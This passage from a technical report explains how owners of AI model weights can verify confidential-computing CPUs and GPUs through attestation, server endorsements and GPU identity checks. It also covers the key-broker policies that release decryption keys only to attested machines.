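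A shorter list is more useful. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users could accept only specific CPUs they know are in secure locations. For the owner with one rented server, the list has one entry. The owner must get it from the provider through a separate, authenticated channel, because an attacker can supply a valid certificate for their own machine. If the provider moves the VM to another server, the identifier changes and the owner must approve the new one.

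A published list works for the CPU only. It says nothing about which GPUs are in each server.

### Endorsements signed by the machine's owner

A provider with many thousands of servers can sign a certificate for each one instead of distributing a complete list. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), uses another identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID). The server generates it at installation, and the provider signs a statement that the machine with this PIID belongs to its fleet. The verifier compares that PIID with the one in Intel's certificate. According to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), this lets a relying party learn the owner's identity without trusting the attestation service or anything the platform claims about itself.

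A factory reset gives the server a new PIID and makes the old endorsement useless. This helps if someone may have stolen the machine's keys, because a report under the old identity no longer matches a current endorsement.

Sakurai (2026) reports in *TEE Anchor* that Intel now supplies POE with DCAP, its standard attestation software for data centres. The survey's statement that Intel had not yet released tools for POE is therefore out of date. POE supports only Intel's SGX and TDX, so a model owner who rents an AMD machine can't use it.

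AMD has an older mechanism with a similar effect, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. It replaces the chip's own signing key with one that AMD certifies for a registered cloud provider, so a valid signature also identifies the provider. Sakurai notes that AMD intends it for cloud providers, not for other organisations that run their own servers.

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, applies the same idea to TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA:

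1. The organisation's administrator checks the CPU maker's evidence for a server and reads the chip's identifier from it.
2. The organisation signs a certificate that contains the identifier and the type of TEE.
3. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two identifiers.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX, averaged over at least 200 runs. The organisation can also revoke its certificate for a compromised or sold server without waiting for the CPU maker to act. Sakurai tested the design on real TDX and SGX machines and with SEV-SNP evidence, but emulated Arm's system because no production hardware existed. The experiments measured speed, while the argument that a stolen key fails the test comes from the design. That argument holds as long as the organisation hasn't endorsed the key's original server.

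An endorsement is only as reliable as the organisation's control of its servers. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, in *Mind the Gap*, point out that a dishonest data centre operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building. The machine would keep its identity and continue to pass until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. Short expiry dates limit this but require more frequent signing. A similar problem can arise if someone had the server long enough before installation to steal its keys. Sakurai recommends that organisations reset a machine's platform identity when they deploy it, if the hardware allows it.

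### Evidence from the data centre's TPM

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which adds a second signer that belongs to the infrastructure provider. DCEA combines the TDX quote with signed evidence from a TPM whose certificate comes from that provider.

The TDX evidence and the virtual TPM's statement have to describe the same VM. As the VM boots, TDX and the virtual TPM each record measurements of its firmware, kernel and settings in separate registers, and the verifier compares the overlapping values. Two VMs started from the same image would have the same values, so the guest also puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into its TDX evidence. If the host substitutes a TPM statement from another machine, the key that signed it won't match the hash.

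DCEA also uses Intel's Trusted Execution Technology on servers where an untrusted party runs the hypervisor. This technology measures the hypervisor as it starts and records the result in the physical TPM. An ownership endorsement doesn't include this measurement, so Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider DCEA better suited to networks whose participants don't trust each other. They think POE's simpler guarantee may be enough in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns the hardware and runs the host.

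Rezabek and colleagues built DCEA on Google Cloud's bare-metal TDX servers and proved its security against an attacker who controls the host's software. An attacker with a stolen Intel key is harder to defend against, because they can choose every field of the TDX quote, including the hash of the TPM's key, and might obtain matching TPM evidence from a VM rented at the same provider. An owner worried about forged quotes should therefore also check the CPU's identifier.

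DCEA also depends on specific platform features. SEV-SNP has no registers that software can extend after launch, so the design doesn't yet work there. It doesn't work with Azure's setup either, because the measurements of Microsoft's paravisor and those of the guest cover different components and the verifier can't match them. Reading the TPM is slower than checking a certificate, taking about 550 milliseconds for a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one, according to figures Sakurai cites from the DCEA work.

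### The Proof of Cloud alliance

"Proof of Cloud" is also the name of an alliance that keeps a shared register of CPU identifiers and their physical locations. The register is meant for cases where the provider can't or won't sign anything itself. Members verify a server's location and then vote on adding the server, so no single company controls the register.

The alliance plans three levels of assurance. At the lowest, people visit a site and confirm that the hardware is there. The middle level would add DCEA's TPM evidence, and the highest would monitor the hardware continuously. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, only the lowest level was in operation, and the public could not yet query the register. A site visit is better evidence than an unsupported claim by the operator, but every CPU needs one, and someone could move the machine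 the next day.

The networks have mostly chosen a simpler solution, which is to control who can join. According to the survey, every network that published a response to the attacks either already did this or started to. None continued to admit machines based only on a valid attestation report.

| Remedy | Who vouches for the machine | Supported CPUs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known CPUs | Cloud provider or the model owner | Intel and AMD | Someone has to keep the list current |
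| POE | The machine's owner | Intel | An endorsed server can leave the building |
| AMD's provider key | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD | Open only to cloud providers |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own servers | Intel, AMD and Arm | An endorsed server can leave the building |
| DCEA | Cloud provider, through a certified TPM | Intel so far | Complex, and needs matching measurements |
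| Proof of Cloud alliance | Several organisations together | CPUs that members have registered | Relies on site visits |

### Extending the remedies to the GPU

None of these schemes identifies a GPU. They still help against GPU relays, because the guest's check is credible only if the CPU report is genuine. Once the owner has good reason to believe that no attacker has physical access to the CPU, they can trust a measured guest to reject a borrowed GPU report. The schemes don't stop a guest from accepting GPU evidence from the network, and they don't show where the GPU is.

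The owner could keep a list of approved GPUs, identified by the `ueid` in each report. On its own this would be weak, because every customer who rents an approved GPU can request its report. An attacker could therefore borrow evidence from a listed GPU as easily as from any other.

A list of pairs would be stronger. Let $c$ be the CPU's identifier and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ the identifiers of the GPUs in the same server. The provider signs the whole combination, and the owner requires

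$$(c, \{u_1, \dots, u_n\}) \in L$$

Suppose an attacker breaks into a provider's host software and attaches a report from a GPU in rack 12 to a genuine CPU report from rack 3. The provider's record lists different GPUs for that CPU, so the owner rejects the combination even if the guest never compared the certificates. In the TEE.fail demonstration, this check would have required the stolen CPU key and the borrowed GPU report to come from a single server in the provider's record.

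TEE Anchor's certificate has no field for GPUs, but an organisation could add one using the same type of extension that holds the chip's identifier. It would then have to issue a new certificate whenever it replaced a GPU. The certificate would show only that the devices share a server, so the guest would still have to confirm that the VM uses those GPUs.

NVIDIA's topology check for eight Hopper GPUs doesn't provide this link, because it can't show which CPU the board is connected to. If the CPU report is forged, there is also no guest to run the check.

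Timing could reveal some relays, because a message takes longer to reach a distant machine than a local device. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that DCEA exposes long detours by limiting how long the CPU and TPM may take to answer challenges sent at the same time. Relays of GPU evidence would be much harder to detect this way. Attesting a VM and its GPU took more than a second in the *EnclaveX* test, whereas a signal in optical fibre can travel to a machine 100 kilometres away and back in about one millisecond. That delay is less than a thousandth of the total, and a relay to the next rack would add far less. Software inside the VM could time individual messages to the GPU more precisely, but a forged guest could report false timings.

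## Could a swapped or unprotected GPU in the same server go unnoticed?

The host can change the GPU behind a confidential VM without a second machine or a stolen key, because it assigns GPUs to VMs, updates the cards' firmware and sets their mode as part of its normal work. NVIDIA (2025) added support for several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU, so the server may already contain a replacement. If the CPU report is genuine and the guest runs the expected software, what the guest notices depends on what the host changed and when.

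### When a mode change takes effect

The GPU's confidential computing mode can be on, off or developer tools. When it is on, all the GPU's firewalls are active and its performance counters are off, because an attacker could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. An NVIDIA technical blog post describes developer tools as a partial mode with the security protections disabled. But *k8s cc manager*, NVIDIA's catalogue page for a tool that sets modes on server clusters, lists all supported security features as enabled and only the blocks on profiling and debugging as lifted. Profiling is possible under both descriptions, so a model owner should treat developer tools mode as unprotected.

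An administrator on the host sets a GPU's confidential mode with a command-line tool. Lenovo Press publishes a short loop that switches every GPU in a server to that mode and resets each one. On a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers under common management, the administrator instead attaches a label to a server, and NVIDIA's software changes the mode and resets the GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, a label on one server overrides the cluster's default, so a single server can run with the mode off in a cluster whose default is on.

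The reset is necessary because a new setting takes effect only after one. Gu and colleagues explain that a memory chip attached to the GPU can store the setting until then. A host could therefore store "off" while the VM is using the GPU. Checks would correctly show that the mode was on until the next reset, after which the GPU would be unprotected.

The guest normally can't change the GPU's confidential computing (CC) mode, so if it finds the wrong mode, it can only refuse the GPU. Moon (2025), in *How can I change the CC mode of H100 NVL*, describes trying to turn the mode off from inside an Azure confidential VM, where NVIDIA's tool stopped with a permission error.

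### Status commands and signed measurements

Cluster labels are the weakest evidence of the mode. One label records the mode that NVIDIA's software last applied, and another, `nvidia.com/cc.ready.state`, becomes "true" when that mode is on. Both come from the operator's side and carry no hardware signature, so a dishonest operator can write any value. The second label is separate from the GPU's own ready state, despite its name.

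Running a command inside the VM is a better check. Google Cloud tells administrators to run `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` and look for "CC status: ON", and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for new installations, also relies on a status query. The output is only text from software in the guest, so a remote owner can trust it only if the CPU's measurement covers that software.

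The signed claims that NVIDIA defines don't include the mode, so the owner can only infer it from `measres`.

A GPU's status commands can return normal values when one of its signed measurements is wrong. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, 2026) describes an H100 in a TDX machine on Google Cloud. The status commands returned "ON" and "PRODUCTION", and the report's signature, nonce and certificates were all valid, but attestation failed after reboots on 19 February and 2 March because one firmware measurement didn't match. The measurement had the same unexpected value both times, and a full stop and start of the VM fixed the problem. This looks more like a fault than an attack, but someone who ran only the status commands would have missed it.

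The claims `secboot` and `dbgstat` were also empty in that token, which lripoll96 attributes to a known NVIDIA bug. A policy that rejects a GPU when `dbgstat` is "enabled" would let an empty value through, so it's safer to require "disabled".

### A different genuine GPU

The host can replace GPU A with GPU B before the VM starts. If B has acceptable firmware and runs in confidential mode, the owner loses nothing, because any protected GPU will do for the weights. The danger is that someone applies an earlier verdict about A to B.

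The measured guest must detect this. It should compare the identifier in the verdict with that of the GPU it is about to use, and compare the certificate from the encrypted session's handshake with the one on the report. The certificate comparison also exposes a host that leaves B in place but returns a neighbour's report, or a report from another machine. The same-server swap has so far only been reasoned about, not demonstrated.

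An operator might also substitute a cheaper GPU, such as an H100 for an H200. The model claim alone probably doesn't distinguish the two, because both contain the GH100 chip and the claim for an H100 in the token from lripoll96 is "GH100 A01 GSP BROM". COCOON nevertheless lists "H200, not H100 or A100" among the facts that GPU attestation proves. The guest could also check the amount of GPU memory, since an H200 has 141 GB and the H100 in the lripoll96 token has 80 GB.

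### A GPU with old firmware

The host can write an older, genuine VBIOS to the card's flash memory. It can't substitute an older version of the firmware that the driver supplies, provided the CPU's measurement covers the driver package in the VM.

The manifest check doesn't enforce a minimum version, so a GPU can pass attestation with a VBIOS older than NVIDIA's listed minimum. The same H100 passed after a fresh start on 1 March 2026 with VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.01. In August 2025, NVIDIA had listed 96.00.D9.00 as the minimum for confidential mode on an H100 with its new driver release. The fields appear to be hexadecimal, so CF comes before D9. NVIDIA's list covers supported combinations, so being below the minimum isn't evidence of a security flaw.

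The owner's verifier or the measured guest has to set the minimum and compare it with the version claim in the token. One threshold won't work for all Hopper GPUs, because NVIDIA's minimum for the H800, 96.00.5E.00.02, would admit much older firmware on an H100. The model claim may name only the chip, so the owner needs to know from the rental contract or another source which product the server contains.

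### A GPU with confidential mode off

An unnoticed, unprotected GPU would do the most damage, because the host can read its memory while the application runs normally. A server can also have confidential computing mode on for some GPUs and off for others. NVIDIA's release notes describe a driver setting for machines in which one VM has a GPU with the mode off.

It is unclear whether the signed report identifies such a GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, which covers the older Python software, tells users who can't retrieve a report to check that confidential mode is on. This suggests that the older software couldn't get a report from a GPU with that mode off. NVIDIA's newer software can attest GPUs outside confidential mode, so an owner shouldn't assume the request will fail.

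The encrypted session is a better sign that the GPU is protected. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver and GPU set up an SPDM session when confidential mode is on. A measured driver that requires this session should therefore send nothing to an ordinary GPU.

A hostile host might try to imitate a protected GPU. It would have to answer the guest's status query, complete the handshake with a certificate of its own, and then fetch a signed report from a protected GPU elsewhere in the server. The handshake alone wouldn't stop this, because NVIDIA's driver accepts any certificate during it. But the report would come with a different certificate from the one used in the handshake, and the guest would find the mismatch if it compared the two. A guest that skips this comparison can't reliably tell whether the GPU is protected. This argument is based on the published design and has not been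 tested on hardware.

NVIDIA's installation checklist requires the operator to switch a GPU out of confidential mode before going live and confirm that the system "fails closed", meaning it releases no key. The checklist requires the same outcome for a modified guest image and for expired verification data. An owner can ask the provider to run the GPU test with a dummy key and send the resulting token, which would also show how `measres` behaves on that combination of GPU and driver.

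### A GPU in developer mode

NVIDIA's documentation is clearer about developer mode. According to the release notes, attestation fails for a GPU that started in this mode, and the troubleshooting guide lists it as a possible cause of a mismatch between the measurements and the manifests. At least one measured item must therefore change with the developer setting, so `measres` covers this mode indirectly. The verifier detects the mismatch, but the guest or the owner's key service has to act on it.

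The ready state gives no protection here, because a GPU in developer mode starts in that state. NVIDIA lists this as a known issue and advises users to attest the GPU before giving it any work.

A mismatch can also have a harmless cause. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. According to an NVIDIA advisory, drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the repaired state, so attestation fails on a GPU that still works normally.

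The owner can't tell from the failed result alone whether the host selected developer mode or the card was repaired. The guest should refuse the GPU in either case, and the operator can then update the driver and try again. Configuring the verifier to ignore the failing record would be quicker, but if that record also changes in developer mode, the exception would let a GPU without full protection go unnoticed.

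### A second GPU added later

Suppose a VM starts with one attested GPU and receives the model key. An hour later, the host hot-plugs a second GPU, in ordinary mode, into the running VM. If the serving software looks for new devices and spreads the model across all of them, it sends part of the weights to a GPU that nobody checked. The owner's token is still valid, but it covers only the first GPU. The outcome is similar to leaving a GPU out of the original request, except that here the request covered every GPU attached at the time.

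In their draft token format, Kostal and colleagues assume that a VM receives its GPUs at deployment and keeps the same set for its whole life. The draft requires hot-plugging to be blocked, because the attestation result describes the machine only as it was when the verifier's evidence was current. Any change to the set requires a full new attestation.

The draft doesn't specify who should block added devices. The host controls which devices the VM can see, but under this threat model the guest can't trust the host not to add one, so the guest has to enforce the rule itself. The guest's builder could leave hot-plug support out of the measured kernel, or have the measured software start the driver only for GPUs whose identifiers appear in the accepted result. TDISP also keeps a new device from reaching private memory until the guest accepts it. Without TDISP, the main safeguard is the guest's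 choice of where to send data.

This case is also reasoned from the design.

### A GPU replaced or reset after attestation

The host can also wait until the guest has checked GPU A and loaded the weights, and then put GPU B in its place. The session keys prevent this from happening silently. If $K_A$ is a key that the driver shares with A, and $K_B$ is any key that B holds, then for a message $p$

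$$\mathrm{Dec}_{K_B}\big(\mathrm{Enc}_{K_A}(p)\big) = \text{failure}$$

B can't decrypt the driver's messages or produce replies that the driver accepts, so the job stops with errors.

Resetting A and keeping it in the slot has the same effect. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the memory becomes visible on the system bus. The host therefore can't use a reset to read the weights, and the driver can't continue the old session. Ordinary maintenance can also break the connection. Google Cloud warns administrators not to restart the NVIDIA service that keeps the driver loaded, because doing so may force a VM reboot.

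The protection ends when the driver starts again. It opens a new session with whatever GPU is now in the slot, and any mode change that the host stored earlier has taken effect. The VM may still have the model key, or may read it from its own encrypted disk, so it could load the weights onto the new GPU without contacting the owner. For this reason, the guest should treat every reset as a first start:

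1. Stop the application and discard the earlier GPU verdict.
2. Start the driver, which opens a new session.
3. Request a report with a new nonce and verify it.
4. Compare the report's certificate with the one from the new handshake.
5. Check the mode, the firmware version and the identifier.
6. Set the GPU to ready, and only then load the weights.

An earlier pass isn't enough. The H100 on Google Cloud passed attestation after starting at 17:19 on 1 March, then failed after an automatic reboot at 12:01 the next day. An eight-hour token issued at 11:00 on 2 March would have remained valid for almost seven hours after the state it described had ended. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation, which limits how long a change can go unnoticed. Requiring a check at each reset is stricter, because it leaves no interval in which the weights can reach an unchecked GPU.

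### Evidence collected for another purpose

Data centre operators also need to know which firmware their GPUs run. They can get evidence of this from a GPU "out of band", through a management path outside the VM. Kostal and colleagues distinguish this infrastructure attestation from in-band attestation, which concerns a GPU in use by a confidential VM.

Suppose an operator checks its whole fleet every night. The verifier checks only whether the firmware is genuine and current, so it gives a positive verdict on an idle GPU with confidential mode off. The next day, the host sends this verdict to the owner's key service. The signature is valid, and the verdict is correct for an inventory check. If the service looks only for a positive GPU result, it wrongly concludes that the GPU protects the VM's data. A new nonce doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the host could pass the owner's nonce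 to the GPU through the management path.

The draft's `ear_nvidia_purpose` claim is meant to prevent this confusion. An owner with a GPU that uses encrypted shared memory would require

$$\text{purpose} = \text{CC-Bounce-Buffer}$$

and reject a token with an infrastructure purpose. The draft marks many other GPU claims as optional but not this one, so the key service should also reject a token that lacks it.

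The claim is only as reliable as the verifier's method of determining the purpose, which the draft doesn't specify. If the verifier copied a label from the request, the host could choose the label. The claim also identifies a type of use, not a particular VM. NVIDIA's current tokens don't contain the claim, so for now the measured guest should request the report through its own driver and refuse any GPU evidence that arrives from outside. No one has publicly demonstrated purpose confusion, but Kostal and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, took the risk seriously enough to add a claim to address it.

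### Pinning the GPU's identifier

Several of these checks depend on recognising a particular GPU. The owner can "pin" it by recording its identifier, $u^*$, after a good attestation and requiring the identifier $u$ in every later token to satisfy

$$u = u^*$$

Pinning makes attestation fail if a GPU is swapped for another genuine one, even if nothing is wrong with the replacement. It doesn't detect a change of mode or firmware on the same chip, so the other checks are still needed.

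NVIDIA's current tokens give the identifier in the `ueid` claim. The sample token by Kostal and colleagues has a placeholder for it inside the entry for one matched measurement, so a rule written for one format won't work with the other. The Kostal format can also include the GPU's public attestation key. Pinning that key is stricter, because the GPU derives it from its firmware measurements as well as its fused secret. The check would detect a change to the measured firmware, but it would also fail after every legitimate update to that firmware.

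Permanent pins are awkward in a cloud. After a technician replaces a broken card, the VM can't start work until its owner approves the new identifier. A memory repair keeps the same chip, so its identifier should survive. Scheduling is harder to handle than repairs, because a VM may get a different GPU each time it starts. The VM that lripoll96 describes uses spare capacity and stops and starts every day, so its GPU may change each morning. The owner could accept a list of 1,000 GPUs from the provider, but then a swap within that list would go unnoticed.

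Including the identifier in the token also weakens privacy, because the identifier stays the same for the life of the chip. Two customers who compare their tokens can learn that they rented the same GPU, and someone who collects many tokens could estimate the size of a provider's fleet or follow a card from one data centre to another. A verifier can avoid this by comparing the identifier and putting only the result in the token.

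For most owners, pinning the GPU for one session is a sensible compromise. When the guest accepts a GPU, it records the identifier and refuses any other GPU until it completes a new attestation. This catches a swap during a job and lets the provider choose a different GPU for the next job.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Main signal | Who has to check | Remaining gap | Shown or reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
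| Different genuine GPU | Different identifier, or a certificate that doesn't match the handshake | Measured guest | Someone may reuse a verdict about the previous GPU | Reasoned for a swap within one server |
| Old firmware | VBIOS version in the token | Owner's verifier or measured guest | `measres` enforces no minimum | Shown: an H100 below NVIDIA's listed minimum passed |
| Confidential mode off | No encrypted session with the attested GPU, and the status query | Measured guest | No signed mode claim, and the effect on `measres` is undocumented | Reasoned |
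| Developer mode | `measres` fails | Verifier, with the guest or key service acting on the result | The GPU is ready from the start, and harmless faults can look the same | Documented by NVIDIA |
| GPU added later | An identifier missing from the accepted result | Measured guest | The owner's existing token stays valid | Reasoned |
| GPU replaced or reset | The session breaks | Measured guest, after every reset | The guest can reload the weights without contacting the owner | Loss of keys documented; a changed measurement after reboot shown, apparently from a fault |
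| Evidence for another purpose | `ear_nvidia_purpose` | Owner's key service | The claim is only a proposal, and its basis in signed evidence is open | Reasoned |

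## How are model-weight keys released only to an attested CPU and GPU?

The checks on the VM and GPU protect the weights only if a failed check prevents the release of the decryption key. A service called a key broker holds the keys and releases one only when the attestation result meets the owner's policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a reference architecture for running proprietary models on self-hosted Kubernetes clusters, calls attestation the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable, because a program can't get the key just by asking for it.

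### One release, from encryption to loading

Suppose the model owner rents a TDX VM with one H100 and runs its own broker. A release goes as follows.

1. The owner encrypts the weights $W$ with a random key $K$ and uploads only the ciphertext $C$. The broker receives $K$ and the release policy.
2. The VM starts. Its measured software opens a session with the GPU, verifies the GPU's report, and compares the report's certificate with the one from the handshake.
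3. The guest asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a fresh nonce, $n$.
4. The guest creates a key pair. The private half, $sk$, stays in the VM's encrypted memory.
5. The guest gets a new GPU report containing $n$. It also writes a short statement, $s$, with the GPU's mode and the result of the certificate comparison.
6. The guest obtains a CPU report whose report data covers the nonce, the public key $pk$, the GPU evidence $E$ and the statement. It sends everything to the broker.
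7. The broker has a verifier check both sets of evidence, recomputes the hash in the report data, and applies the policy. If every condition holds, it encrypts $K$ to $pk$ and sends the result.
8. The guest recovers $K$, makes the GPU ready, and decrypts the weights in its private memory. The driver encrypts them again with the session keys for the trip to the GPU.

The hash in step 6 extends the one for a CPU and GPU report with a digest of the guest's statement:

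$$\text{report data} = \mathrm{SHA512}\big(n \,\|\, pk \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(E) \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(s)\big)$$

The last two steps then use two layers of encryption:

$$c = \mathrm{Enc}_{pk}(K), \qquad K = \mathrm{Dec}_{sk}(c), \qquad W = \mathrm{Dec}_{K}(C)$$

The broker handles only $K$, never the weights, so it does the same small amount of work for a model of any size. $K$ is 32 bytes long if the owner uses AES-256.

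The connection to the broker would normally use TLS, but TLS shouldn't be the only protection for $K$. Attested TLS is meant to end in a verified TEE, but an attacker can silently divert it to another machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and reported in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). If the broker encrypts $K$ to the public key in the CPU's evidence, that machine receives only $c$, which it can't decrypt without $sk$.

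The broker therefore has to take $pk$ from the evidence, not from the connection. In the draft token format by Kostal and colleagues, the verifier extracts the guest's temporary public key from the evidence and lists it in the signed token under `ephemeral-transfer-keys`, so a broker that never sees the raw evidence can still encrypt to the right key.

### A sample policy

The owner's policy for this server could look like this:

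```
RELEASE weight_key IF ALL OF:

 1  request.nonce        in  unused_nonces_from_this_broker
 2  age(request.nonce)   <=  5 minutes
 3  cpu.report_data      ==  hash(nonce, public_key, gpu_evidence, statement)
 4  cpu.measurements     in  approved_builds
 5  cpu.platform_status  ==  "UpToDate"
 6  cpu.debug            ==  off
 7  count(gpus)          ==  1
 8  gpu.nonce            ==  request.nonce
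 9  gpu.model            starts with "GH100"
10  gpu.measurements     ==  "success"
11  gpu.vbios            >=  96.00.D9.00
12  statement.gpu_mode   ==  "ON"
13  statement.bound      ==  true
14  result.expires       >   now

IF ANY VALUE IS MISSING: DENY
```

The policy assumes the verifier has already rejected bad signatures and any revoked certificates. The values in lines 12 and 13 come from the guest's statement, since neither chip signs them. The broker can rely on them only because line 4 limits the guest to builds the owner has examined. An owner worried about forged CPU reports would add a line for the server's identifier.

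Line 5 can block key release in ordinary operation. When Intel publishes a security advisory, a machine's status may change from "UpToDate" to "OutOfDate", and VMs on it then can't get their key after a restart until the provider installs the update. The owner can allow a grace period for advisories it has judged minor. An AMD report has no such status, so on SEV-SNP the owner would set minimum firmware versions instead.

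Three requests show how the policy works. The values are illustrative, and all three requests meet the conditions not shown.

| Value | First start | After the provider replaces the GPU | After a guest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| VM measurements (line 4) | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| GPU measurements (line 10) | success | success | success |
| VBIOS (line 11) | 96.00.D9.00.01 | 96.00.CF.00.01 | 96.00.D9.00.01 |
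| GPU mode (line 12) | ON | ON | ON |
| Bound (line 13) | true | true | unknown |
| Decision | Release | Deny at line 11 | Deny at line 13 |

The second request comes from a genuine, protected GPU whose firmware matches NVIDIA's manifest for that version. It fails only because the owner set a minimum firmware version. In the third, a fault in the new guest build keeps the verifier from reading the handshake's certificate, so the guest can't make the comparison and writes "unknown". The owner had approved the build without noticing the fault. A policy that rejected only "false" would have released the key.

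The operator can't fix the server without knowing which check failed. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* calls for the broker to record its decisions in a security log, with the image digest, the policy version and the reason for any failure, but without keys or customer data.

### Trustee and NVIDIA's reference architecture

Trustee, the Confidential Containers framework, comes closest to the procedure above because its attestation service receives both the CPU's and the GPU's evidence. By default, Trustee denies requests from clients without valid TEE evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. It stores each secret under its own path, and the release policy determines which guests may receive it.

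The verdict on the GPU affects the release of a key only if the release policy checks it. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* lists separate policies for CPU evidence, GPU evidence and the release of resources. The first two determine the verdict on each device, and the third determines which verdicts are needed to release a given secret. A release policy that requires only a positive verdict for `cpu0` would send the weight key to a VM whose GPU failed attestation, or to a VM with no GPU. NVIDIA's configuration checklist therefore specifies a policy that covers both the CPU platform and the GPU's manifests.

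The standard download of Trustee's client tool produces fake evidence for testing whether the services respond. The default policy rejects this evidence, and an owner who replaces that policy should confirm that the new one does too. NVIDIA warns that the installation file for Trustee 0.21.0 downloads whatever software is currently labeled "latest". An owner who has reviewed version 0.21.0 should pin the exact images, or the broker may run unreviewed code.

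NVIDIA's reference architecture is a complete system built around Trustee. The architecture's open-source version reached general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, while Red Hat's version offers confidential GPUs only as a technology preview. Each pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys, runs in its own confidential VM. One program in the VM requests the model key, and another obtains the nonce and collects the evidence. The broker then checks the CPU, GPU, guest, workload and runtime policy before it releases the key.

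The architecture gives the model provider control of the release policy, but in NVIDIA's flow, the confidential computing software provider and the platform operator register the reference values. An operator who can add a measurement to the approved list can approve its own guest image, and the policy will then allow that image to receive the key. A model provider that distrusts the operator should run the reference-value service itself, or at least review every new entry before the broker uses it.

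The host can also legitimately send instructions into the VM, because Kubernetes starts and manages containers through requests to an agent in the guest. If the agent accepted every request, the host could wait for a valid key release and then have the agent open a shell inside the VM that holds the decrypted weights. An agent security policy limits what the host may request, and NVIDIA says a complete attestation has to cover this policy as well as the hardware. In the example, line 4 should accept only builds with a suitably strict policy.

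### When several programs share one VM

*C8s* normally puts a whole Kubernetes server inside one confidential VM, so many pods share the same CPU measurement. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that this measurement covers the VM at launch, before Kubernetes schedules containers on it. A pod serving the model therefore has the same attestation as a pod running a debugging tool on the same server. If the broker checked only that measurement, either pod could fetch the key.

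The broker therefore also needs to identify the program, and it can't rely on Kubernetes' control software for this because that software is outside the trusted boundary. In Confidential AI's design, a pod receives the key only if it runs the right container image with the right arguments. The arguments matter because an approved program might write data to a different place if it is started with different arguments.

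Successful attestation of a server's GPU doesn't show which pod is using it. An owner who wants to rule out other tenants' programs on the same GPU can run each pod in its own VM, which *C8s* also supports.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Azure's secure key release evaluates a token instead of raw evidence. The owner attaches a policy to a key in Microsoft's key-storage service, which releases the key when a token from an accepted attestation service contains the required claims. The policy can therefore enforce a GPU condition only if the token contains claims about the GPU.

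The draft format by Kostal and colleagues would supply those claims for TDX machines on Azure, although its binding claim is optional. If a token covers only the CPU and the guest, the owner has to use a guest that checks the GPU before requesting the key. The policy then enforces the GPU check indirectly, by requiring that guest's measurement.

Google Cloud's equivalent uses Confidential Space, a hardened VM image that runs one container and presents a token signed by Google's attestation service. The owner's policy sets conditions on the token. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists conditions for the CPU technology, the debug state and the container's digest. For the GPU, the policy can test the mode, model, identifier, driver version and VBIOS version. Confidential Space supports only one GPU per VM, so the owner doesn't need to check whether a report is missing from one of several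 GPUs.

The mode condition relies on `cc_mode`, which attests to the GPU driver only, not to the whole device, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*. *Add GPU driver installer digest verification* (meetrajvala, 2025) explains that the code behind the claim runs `nvidia-smi` inside the guest and reads the output. Google's signature thus covers a measured program's report about the GPU, much like line 12 in the sample policy, so `cc_mode` is not equivalent to the signed claim that NVIDIA's own tokens lack.

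Google lets the key's owner decide which GPU confidential-computing modes to accept. An early version of the launcher stopped if the mode was off or set to developer tools. A reviewer objected that the launcher should record any value and let the relying party decide, and meetrajvala agreed. The documented values include "OFF" and "DEVTOOLS", so a Google token can be valid even when the GPU is unprotected. An owner who omits the condition `cc_mode == "ON"` could therefore release the key to an unprotected GPU.

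Google's GPU entry also has no field corresponding to `measres`. The policy can require a VBIOS version, but it can't separately require that the 64 measurements matched. For ordinary confidential VMs, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* treats the driver and device checks as separate, with the device check as an additional step. An owner who wants the full comparison in Confidential Space can have the container run NVIDIA's verifier before requesting the key, and name that container's digest in the policy.

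| Design | What the broker sees about the GPU | What the owner must add |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee, including NVIDIA's architecture | The GPU's signed evidence, which NRAS checks by default | A release policy that requires a positive GPU verdict |
| *C8s* | GPU evidence for the whole server | A condition on the program, or one VM per pod |
| Azure secure key release | Only what the attestation token contains | GPU and binding conditions, or a measured guest that checks the GPU |
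| Google Confidential Space | Mode, model, identifier and versions in Google's token | A condition that the mode is "ON", and a check of the measurements |

All four designs still need a measured guest to confirm that the GPU with the good report is the one receiving the weights.

### What a release can't undo

Once the broker has sent $K$, the guest has it in memory, and the GPU soon has the decrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* provides for disabling key release in an emergency, but this stops only later requests. Under the matching test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, decryption should fail during service startup if the key is disabled. A VM that started before the key was disabled still has the weights, and only the operator can shut it down from outside.

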